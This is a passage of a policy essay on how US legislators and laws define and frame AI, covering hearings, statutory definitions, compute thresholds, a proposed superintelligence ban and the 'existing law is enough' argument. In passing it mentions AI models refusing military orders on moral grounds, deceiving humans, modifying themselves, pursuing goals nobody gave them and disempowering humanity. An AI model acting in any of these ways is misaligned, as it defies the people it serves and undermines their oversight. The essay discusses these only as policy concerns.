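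### April 2026: members describe their fears

Seven months later, at a House roundtable on April 16, 2026, Crane asked a panel of experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on the congressman's website. He may not have changed his mind, since his earlier remark was about schools and a person can think the calculator is a good comparison for homework but not for an arms race.

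Members of both parties were worried about AI, but for different reasons. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Timmons, who had been cheerful about Amazon in 2023, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornography with a person's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the use of AI in the war with Iran and to the energy it consumed. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. His concern shows that a legislator who fears AI won't necessarily want stricter limits on it.

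Dave Min, a California Democrat, said that without proper planning "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would pass sensible rules in time. Johnson, a Republican, had said something similar in 2023. Burlison was still enthusiastic. He compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how a congressional district could attract AI firms.

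Many members also mentioned Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had offered only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Such news may do more to change members' minds than any comparison they hear in committee. But the reporter chose which remarks to include and wrote the story around members' fears, so we can't tell from it how often anyone called AI ordinary. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models worked.

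### Decline, committee or party

Continuity framing was still in use in 2025, though there are too few hearings here to tell whether it had become rarer. It seems to depend more on the subject of the hearing than on the committee. Members discussing telephone networks mentioned phones, while senators questioning the heads of AI companies heard about cures, genies and China. Guthrie said his committee had already held another hearing that year on the "existential opportunities and risks" of AI, and the House Oversight subcommittee heard about both tractors and superintelligence in one afternoon.

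Republicans and Democrats both said that AI was part of everyday life, and they mostly disagreed about what to do next. Hudson and Guthrie wanted light regulation, while Matsui, Pallone and Gary Peters wanted stronger protections. One exception was Scott Peters, who agreed with Republicans that 50 sets of state rules would be impractical and objected mainly to giving Congress ten years to replace them. In the survey of state legislators by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff before ChatGPT, the parties were also much further apart on regulation than on how serious the risks were. Whether a member has compared AI to GPS is therefore little help in predicting how that member will vote, and the member's party is probably a better guide.

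## How the claim enters legal definitions of AI

When a committee drafts a bill on AI, it has to define the term, and opponents use the claim that AI is already in everyday use to object to the text. They argue that if AI is already in phones, banks and email, a law on AI would be a law on phones, banks and email. They call such a law overbroad, meaning that it covers much more than it should. This objection is easier to judge than most of what speakers said at the hearings because anyone can check it against the bill's definition.

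### From "AI is everywhere" to "the bill covers everything"

The overbreadth argument, spelled out, goes like this:

1. Everyday software uses AI.
2. The bill regulates AI.
3. So the bill regulates everyday software.

The overbreadth argument resembles the argument from safe GPS to safe AI, which failed because "AI" changed its meaning partway through. Here the conclusion does follow if a bill's definition includes route planners, because "AI" then means the same thing in both premises. If the definition includes only very large models, the meaning changes again and the argument fails as the GPS one did.

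Even when the argument succeeds, it may not matter much, because a definition determines which systems a law covers, while other sections determine what people must do about them. In March 2025, a Georgia senate committee considered a bill that defined AI and required state agencies to report any use of it, including the vendor's name and whether the system reached conclusions independently. The state house had passed it unanimously, according to Atlanta Civic Circle. Republican Brad Thomas, who wrote the bill, said AI was going to be "interwoven in our society" and that some systems were biased, so the state needed guardrails. A broad definition might oblige a few officials to report their spam filters, which is a nuisance, but it would be absurd if the same definition meant they needed a licence for them.

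### Testing the federal definition

The best-known definition in federal law, from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, describes AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It then says that such systems perceive an environment, automatically turn what they perceive into a model, and use the model to formulate options. The opening is almost word for word a 2019 definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

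Here is how four kinds of software fare:

| System | What it produces | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | The answer to a sum | No |
| Spam filter | A decision that a message is junk | Yes if it learned from examples, arguable if it follows a fixed list of words |
| Route planner | A recommended route and a predicted arrival time | Yes, at least for the arrival time |
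| Frontier model | Text, code, advice, actions | Yes |

The definition easily excludes a calculator because the answer to a sum isn't a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A thermostat is harder to exclude because it decides when to turn on the heating, which influences a real environment, and people set its objective. Only the sentence about models seems to exclude it, and people who quote the definition often omit that sentence, as Giella (2026) does in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

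The definition might also leave out a dangerous kind of system. It refers to "human-defined objectives", so read literally, it might exclude a system that had picked up a goal nobody gave it. A court would probably avoid that result by finding some human objective in the system's history. Still, the OECD replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit" in 2023, and the European Union and Colorado used the newer wording. The federal definition hasn't changed.

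The definition puts a spam filter that learns in the same category as a frontier model. That was reasonable for the 2020 Act, which mostly coordinated research, because a broad definition does little harm to a research programme. But drafters have since used the definition for other purposes. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy used it, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. If a drafter copied it into a law requiring safety audits, opponents would have a sound argument that the law covers too much.

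### Colorado's list of exclusions

The obvious fix is to name the harmless software and exclude it, as Colorado did in its 2024 AI law. The law was mainly about discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which it defined as AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or health care. It excluded technologies such as calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases, video games and spam filters from that category. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's effective date.

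The list of excluded technologies seems to have made no difference. A listed technology was excluded unless it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, but a system that didn't do this wasn't high-risk anyway. For example, a spam filter that sorts a shopkeeper's email makes no consequential decisions, so the law's main duties wouldn't have applied to it even without the list. If an employer used the same filter to discard job applications, the exclusion wouldn't have applied.

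The bill's mention of calculators may still have helped legislators reassure worried software companies. Saying that the bill didn't cover calculators is quicker than explaining what a "substantial factor" is.

The list also included chatbots that answer consumers' questions, if they had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. A frontier model could therefore appear in the same list as a spreadsheet. This was defensible for a law on discrimination, because a chatbot that explains a recipe doesn't deny anyone a loan. But it would be a bad list to copy into a law on cyberattacks or loss of control, where the main concern is the chatbot's underlying model and the loan software hardly matters.

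Lists of technologies also become outdated. A spreadsheet in 2024 was mostly a grid of formulas, but software companies have been adding generative models to their spreadsheets. Colorado's list ended with "any similar technology", so a court would have had to decide which technologies were similar to web hosting.

### Europe's exclusion of basic data processing

The definition in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to distinguish AI from conventional software. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble says that inference goes beyond "basic data processing" and that the definition shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

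The EU AI Act's definition of AI clearly excludes calculators and spam filters that block a fixed list of words. It covers a filter that learned from examples, but the filter's maker has few obligations under the Act, because most of its duties apply to particular uses, such as hiring, and to general-purpose models.

In February 2025, the European Commission published nonbinding guidelines on the definition of AI. They exclude ordinary database and spreadsheet functions, very simple predictions (such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average), and some classic problem-solving methods, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules. But they include some systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, and mention searching as one of the things such systems do.

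A* is hard to classify. It searches a map, like the AI in the guidelines, but it also relies on a fixed rule of thumb, the straight-line distance, and learns nothing, like the chess program. A lawyer could argue either side. The classification matters little to a driver going to work, but it might matter a great deal to a company that used the same kind of search to assign shifts to its employees.

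The guidelines also exclude some uses of logistic regression, a statistical method that weighs several facts to produce a probability. Under the guidelines, such methods can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, and a long record of established use can be a sign of this. This makes the age claim close to a legal test. Banks have used logistic regression for decades to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so it would be odd if a bank could avoid the Act's requirements by using an older method. The exclusion is mainly about optimisation and may not cover credit scoring. If it did, that would be a mistake, because wrongly refusing someone a loan does the same harm whether the method is old or new.

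### Thresholds for frontier models

California and New York avoided this problem by regulating only the largest models. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A phone doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many, so nobody can plausibly argue that the law covers GPS or song recommendations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

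The difficulty is at the line itself. Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. Training one with 800 billion parameters on the same text takes 9.6 × 10²⁵, which falls below the threshold, though most users would probably struggle to tell the two models apart.

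Developers can also get more ability from the same amount of training by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which doesn't count as training. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, raised both points in comments on a draft report for California on frontier models. It warned that a threshold can also be too broad, continuing to cover large models after experience has shown that their risks are manageable. LawAI argued that a threshold will, by default, stop matching the systems lawmakers had in mind, so updating it may be the most important part of the policy. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

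New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation directly. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, plus a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

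A threshold can measure a model's ability instead of its size. Under the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency tests new models against a secret benchmark and decides which ones count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Ability is closer than size to what people worry about, and testing for it could catch a small but dangerous model. However, developers can't run the secret test on their own models. Participants in the voluntary scheme may ask whether a model they're still building is likely to qualify, but the public can't check the answer.

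Both kinds of threshold leave out most of the AI that Robin Kelly described in 2018. Software that helps a judge decide who goes free might need a billionth of SB 53's computation threshold. SB 53 isn't meant to cover such software, but a legislator who votes for a frontier bill and believes that AI is now regulated makes the same kind of mistake as the GPS argument. A narrow law can also be more exposed to federal preemption. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* gives SB 53 as an example of a state law that a federal exemption for general laws probably wouldn't protect, because SB 53 singles out AI companies.

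### When every bill is a vote on technology

Some consumer advocates think the drafters' real mistake is using the word AI at all. Williams and Winters wrote *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America after Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI regulation. They object to grouping new technologies whose risks are unknown with older ones whose harms are well documented, "making every bill seem like a referendum on technological progress as a concept". A legislator who wants to stop landlords from using pricing software to raise rents then has to explain that her bill wouldn't hold back research into a cure for cancer.

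They list things that people call AI, from ChatGPT and deepfake generators to fingerprint readers, spam filters and Google Maps. They compare this group with vehicles, because nobody would apply the same rules to a child's bicycle and a commercial airplane. They would call the whole group "automated systems" and have each bill name a technology, setting or harm. Their examples are a ban on intimate deepfakes made without consent, a duty to test decision software for accuracy and bias before anyone sells it, and a ban on chatbots practising therapy.

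This answers the overbreadth argument well, because a bill that never regulates "AI" can't be accused of regulating all of it. Williams and Winters also say that none of that year's AI bills would have regulated everything people call AI. If so, opponents who warned that the bills would cover everyday software were often wrong. But Williams and Winters don't count the bills or offer evidence from legislators that the word "AI" changed votes. They also favor more regulation themselves. Lobbyists who wanted less might well have found another objection if the bills had avoided the word.

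Their remedy, laws on each use, also works better for older systems than for newer ones. Rent-pricing software does one thing, so a law can name it. A single frontier model might both screen job applicants and give mental health advice. The same problem appears in their list, which puts software that sets individual prices under both generative AI, as a kind of agent, and automated decisions. Laws on each use would cover much of what a frontier model does, but not a danger that comes from its general ability, such as helping an attacker in a way no legislator had thought of.

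### Calling all of it "Super Intelligence"

The federal government recently did the opposite and gave AI as a whole a more dramatic name. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't laws. A week earlier, he had complained at the United Nations that the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

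People in the field already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. The order instead defines it as whatever the 2020 Act calls artificial intelligence. If that definition covers an agency's spam filter, the agency is now supposed to call the filter Super Intelligence. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the range of technology that federal law covers. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

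Trump's order justifies the new name by citing what "today's frontier systems" can do, but applies it to everything in the definition, which makes old software seem as powerful as new models. The everyday-use claim has the opposite effect, making new models seem as harmless as old software, though neither changes what a particular program can do.

Here, an administration that doesn't want strict rules presents AI as new. Six days before the order, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to Wiley Rein. Trump sounded slightly less sure on December 4, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", as Giella reported.

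Agencies have struggled to use the new term, "super intelligence," consistently. The State Department told its staff to use it in emails, speeches and job titles but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). One of the department's web pages describes a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, promised that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it.

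The name could still affect the law. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, and his proposal may include changes to the definition of AI. If Congress enacted a definition that only renamed the old category, every later bill on "super intelligence" would have to specify whether it covered simple systems such as spam filters.

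### Would a ban on superintelligence cover today's models?

Less than a week before Trump's order, Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the older sense. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

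The sponsors changed their wording while working on the bill. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to have such abilities. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that *exceeds* human cognitive ability. Both versions also covered any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

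Dropping "match" matters because a system can match people without surpassing them. On September 3, the day the sponsors announced the ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the early wording, a prosecutor could have cited Brockman's statement as evidence against OpenAI.

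Since then, the dispute has mostly been about another part of the bill, which would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

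*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models if its sponsors' press release is accurate. In that September release, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists.

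Automating "the process" of AI research could mean automating all of it, so a model that does a share of the work under human direction might not qualify. It is harder to argue that such a model doesn't "accelerate" research. Reason cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Whether a doubling is "great" is debatable, but a company probably wouldn't want to test that in court, since the bill's criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

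The magazine seems to be right that the bill would plausibly cover some existing frontier models, though that is not necessarily a flaw. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Both statements are consistent with banning some of today's most capable models, which are the ones the sponsors say worry them. Still, somebody who expected the ban to cover only future machines has a reason to object. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wrote that the proposal "clearly goes too far", although he supports a federal AI agency and sees arguments for a temporary pause.

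The bill also reaches ordinary software, which is a more familiar problem. A spam filter that retrains itself whenever a user reports a message is, in a sense, modifying its own functions, and a poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans. No sensible prosecutor would bring a case over either program, and a court could reasonably find that neither trait leads to superintelligence. But the sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting the list to general-purpose models.

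A ban based on the scale of training would avoid most of these arguments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict dangerous research and the size of training runs, while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether a model is deceptive. The drawback, which California accepted, is that the amount of computation used to train a model gives little direct information about what it can do.

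Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a definition, and everyday use would again complicate it. Engineers at AI companies use AI to build better AI whenever they ask a chatbot to fix an error in training code, which they now do all day.

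## The argument that existing law is enough

If legislators can't agree on a definition of AI, they might not need one. Many witnesses have told Congress to leave AI to sectoral regulation, meaning the existing rules and agencies of each field, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical software and banking regulators for loan software. Their argument starts from the tool claim:

1. AI is a tool and does nothing until somebody uses it.
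2. So its harms come from particular uses, such as lending or hiring.
3. The law already covers those uses.
4. So Congress doesn't need a law on the technology.

This is a better argument than the one from GPS because it doesn't depend on AI being safe. Someone who expects AI to cause a lot of fraud can still think that fraud law is the right response. But two of the argument's best-known advocates, IBM and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, agreed that harm comes from how AI is used and still asked Congress for new rules.

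### Wrenches and electric motors

Montgomery (2023), then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, compared AI to a wrench in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, given at a Senate hearing in May 2023. She wrote that AI was "not new" and that at its core it was "just a tool". People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for those products depend mostly on what they are for. She recommended what IBM calls precision regulation, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. A chatbot that suggests restaurants would face lighter rules than software that helps a bank decide who gets a loan.

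Her list of new duties was fairly long. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and test high-risk systems for bias. Developers would also have to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performed and what data they trained it on. This last duty applies however the model is used, so it regulates the tool itself. That is sensible, because a bank can't see what a language model will do the way a mechanic can see what a wrench does.

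IBM had an interest in this approach. It sells AI to other businesses. Montgomery wanted the organisations that deploy high-risk systems to keep monitoring and retesting them, which would put some of the work on IBM's customers.

An opinion piece in The Hill, whose author had also recommended precision regulation to the Senate subcommittee, argued against creating an AI agency. The Federal Railroad Administration knows railroads, and a new AI agency wouldn't. That is a good reason to let railroad regulators check the software that runs trains, but a weaker one for having nobody check a general-purpose model that a railroad, a hospital and a school might all buy.

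Ng, who cofounded the online education company Coursera, preferred to compare AI with electric motors. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, distinguishes a technology from its applications. A motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car is an application. Legislators can list requirements for a blender but can hardly do so for motors in general.

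Ng used this argument against President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which judged a model's risk partly by the amount of computation used to train it. He thought this was as misguided as regulating motors by horsepower. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could run laboratory equipment for making a bioweapon. He concluded that the government should regulate weapons rather than motors.

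The comparison isn't quite right even about motors. Since the 1990s, the federal government has set minimum efficiency standards, which vary with horsepower, for many electric motors. The standards were meant to reduce wasted electricity, a problem that arises in the motor itself, whatever machine it is in. So it can make sense to regulate a component when the component itself causes the problem.

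Large models may also be less predictable than large motors, which matters for Ng's argument. A bigger motor does the same thing with more force, and its makers know in advance what it will do. Eric Schmidt had told the House that the biggest language models have surprised even their makers. If he is right, size is a better clue to a model's risk than horsepower is to a motor's, though still a rough one, as the problem of distillation shows.

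Ng wanted rules for applications, with stricter ones for companies with a large reach. A chatbot with 100 million users would face more duties than a research project with 100 users, and regulators, academics and journalists could get information from the largest platforms. He later used the motor comparison to argue against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest models. He wrote that safety is "a property of the application, not a property of the technology", as quoted in the blog post *How should AI be regulated?*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

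### A "plethora of laws"

The stronger claim, that existing law is already nearly enough, was prominent at a House hearing in March 2024 on Biden's order. Nancy Mace, who chaired it, said there was already "a plethora of laws" on uses of AI, including discrimination and consumer protection law, according to the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). But she also said Congress should close any loopholes it found, and she had introduced a bill to make sure people could be prosecuted for distributing nonconsensual pornography even if someone had altered it with AI.

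Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to override state AI laws and build on the powers agencies already had in each sector instead of creating "an entirely new regulatory superstructure for AI". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, another free-market think tank, said people had been using AI for much longer than they realised, in everyday uses such as credit card fraud detection, talk-to-text and autocomplete. She thought light regulation had worked for the internet and would work again for AI.

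Most of the hearing was instead about whether Biden's order could rely on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era, to make developers tell the government about powerful new models and hand over their test results. Mace and three of the four witnesses thought the act gave him no such power. They may have been right, but a legislator could agree with them and still want Congress to impose the same duty by law.

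Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would pass anything. When one witness said he had counted 28 AI bills under consideration, Connolly replied that none had become law, and that half of the 31 laws this Congress had enacted named post offices. The belief that existing law is enough is convenient for a legislature that is not going to pass new law.

### "No AI exemption"

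Regulators under Biden had used the same premise as a warning. In April 2023, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues declared in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that their legal powers applied to AI "just as they apply to other practices". The signatories headed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's civil rights division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They pointed out that a lender couldn't defend an unlawful credit decision by arguing that its technology was too complex, opaque or new.

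Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, put it more bluntly in the agency's press release: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." A year later, several more agencies, including the departments of Labor and Education, signed a similar statement, according to JD Supra.

Khan's and Mace's statements are interchangeable. Both thought that discrimination and consumer protection law covered AI, but Khan meant that companies should expect prosecution and Mace meant that they should expect few new rules. Some people on both sides also think that nobody can regulate a technology as such. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* compares it to "regulating the wind", yet calls for oversight of AI's effects. Neither idea justifies deregulation unless the speaker also claims that existing law is working well enough, which depends on how agencies enforce it.

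The 2023 statement also created no new rights and was unenforceable, as the agencies noted at the end, so a later administration could drop the policy without changing any law.

### Hiring software

Discrimination in hiring should be the best case for the argument, because the relevant law is old and detailed. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had repeatedly rejected him for jobs at other companies. In June 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let most of the challenged claims proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One claim is that the software screens out disabled people by using signs of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Lin did not need a law on AI to let the claims proceed. TechTarget reported that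 the EEOC had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley, in which it said that existing discrimination law applies to hiring algorithms.

Workday has responded by making the tool claim in court. In November 2026 it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to switch on. An employer could argue that it had simply trusted the software. If courts accepted both arguments, a rejected applicant would have nobody to sue.

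Lin hasn't accepted Workday's argument so far. In 2024 she allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Workday denies that its products discriminate, and the court hasn't decided whether they do.

Applicants can try to prove discrimination in two ways. Disparate treatment means an employer deliberately treated a group worse. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice excluded one group much more often, without a good business reason. Disparate impact is usually the more practical claim with AI, because there may be no human decision to trace, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher*.

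EEOC guidance on AI had endorsed a simple test for disparate impact, the four-fifths rule. Suppose a program passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women on to an interview. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Since that is below 80 percent, the program may have a disparate impact.

The EEOC took the guidance off its website in early 2025, after Trump ordered agencies to review Biden's AI policies, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). That April, Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible, according to Seyfarth's *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Deprioritize Disparate Impact* (2025). Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the EEOC then planned to close all pending charges based only on disparate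 impact by the end of September 2025 and let the people who filed them go to court themselves.

People can still sue, but they have lost the help of the EEOC. Carrier Management (2025) explained that the EEOC can make an employer hand over information early in a case, while private lawyers can't. Applicants need that information because many don't know that software screened them. Claims Journal gives this lack of awareness as one reason for the small number of lawsuits, although surveys suggest that more than 80 percent of American employers use AI in hiring.

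The discrimination statutes changed little between the agencies' 2023 warning and 2026, but an applicant's chance of benefiting from them had probably fallen. Existing law does cover hiring software, as the argument requires, but it may not be enough. A new law requiring employers to tell applicants about the software would make the existing law more effective. By March 2026, with the federal guidance still offline, four states had passed their own laws on AI in employment, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026).

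### Harm before anyone uses the model

The argument works less well for harms that don't come from any use of a system. Ng placed systems still under test in a company's data centre outside regulation. He wrote that such a system is only technology, "essentially a piece of math", and becomes an application when engineers build a product with it.

Existing law does cover some of what happens before then. As Chopra and colleagues noted, the FTC has made companies destroy algorithms they had trained on data they shouldn't have collected. The agency penalized these companies for how they developed their software, and it did so without an AI law.

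Existing law is harder to apply to dangerous abilities. Any ability Anthropic's Mythos model had to hack banks existed before a customer used it. The law against hacking applies to the person who breaks in, and it doesn't plainly require a developer to test for the ability, protect the model from thieves or warn the government. Biden's order tried to fill part of this gap by making developers report on their models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

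Whether existing law is enough also depends on when it acts. A court can compensate someone who was wrongly denied a loan or a job, and the threat of a lawsuit gives lenders and employers a reason to be careful, but neither helps much after an engineered pandemic.

Many existing laws apply before anyone gets hurt. The FDA reviews new drugs before companies can sell them. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft engines separately from the aircraft they go into, so Montgomery's airplane is a product whose main component has its own rules. If lawmakers compare AI to a jet engine, treating it like other technology could therefore mean licensing it.

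Ng could answer that catastrophes are too unlikely to justify such rules, and he tried to put a number on one of them. For AI to wipe out humanity in the next century, he reasoned, three things would have to happen. A leading system would have to adopt a goal that involved killing everyone (less than 1 chance in 1,000), other leading systems would have to fail to stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it would have to gain the means (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives

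1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Splitting a vague fear into steps is a good method, and Ng said his numbers were only an illustration. But the answer depends entirely on the three guesses. Making each one ten times larger raises the result a thousandfold, to 1 in 10,000. The steps are also connected. If one leading system had gone wrong in this way, others trained by similar methods might well have the same fault, which would make them less likely to stop it. In that case, 1 in 100 looks too low.

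Deciding whether developers need their own rules therefore requires an estimate of the danger, which comparing AI to a motor doesn't provide. Ng seems to have recognised this, since he wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other agencies to make better estimates.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. This case was unusual because Congress had no general AI law to replace the state ones. On May 21, a week after the committee approved the ban, one of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation. *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) contains the transcript.

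The chairman, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, opened by saying that people can misuse AI, as they can "every technology", and that longstanding consumer laws already applied to it. Thierer, testifying again, said the ban would not leave consumers unprotected. His evidence included the agencies' 2023 statement. But by then the EEOC had removed its AI guidance, and four weeks before the hearing Trump had ordered agencies to turn away from disparate impact. Thierer was right about the agencies' legal powers, but he was relying on a promise by the previous administration's officials to use them.

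Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told critics to read the bill. He said states could still enforce any law that didn't specifically target AI, including their laws on fraud and deceptive business practices. That exemption follows from the argument that existing law is enough. But the bill would also have stopped states from filling gaps in existing law, unless they could do it with a rule that didn't single out AI.

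One exchange showed how ambiguous the phrase "existing law" can be. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, cited a Washington Post investigation that found New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition in ways that conflicted with a 2022 city ordinance. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce replied that this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue", since there was already a rule against it. But that rule was a local one about a particular kind of AI, and the ban might have prevented anyone from enforcing it.

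Six speakers on the ban's side made these arguments:

| Speaker | Existing law covers AI | Competition with China | Patchwork of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer (R Street Institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heather (US Chamber of Commerce) | Yes | In passing | Yes |
| Obernolte (Republican, California) | Yes | – | Yes |
| Brett Guthrie (Republican, Kentucky) | – | Yes | Yes |
| Russ Fulcher (Republican, Idaho) | – | Yes | Yes |
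| Marc Bhargava (General Catalyst, an investment firm) | – | Yes | Yes |

All six complained about a patchwork of state laws, but only three relied on existing law. The patchwork argument doesn't depend on AI being familiar or safe. Following 50 sets of rules can be expensive for a startup whatever the rules are about, and a strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. Bhargava wanted a federal framework with mandatory disclosures. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork was bad for businesses and consumers, but still called the ban a giveaway to the tech industry.

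The argument about racing China is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is just a tool, because nobody worries about losing a race to build ordinary tools. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, was more consistent. He said that AI was "not just another tool" and was more powerful than anything before it, and concluded that Congress should protect America's competitive edge. Fulcher even objected to a comparison with familiar products. He had heard that Europe was regulating AI under the same product-safety approach as elevators, gas stoves and jet skis, and he doubted that this was wise.

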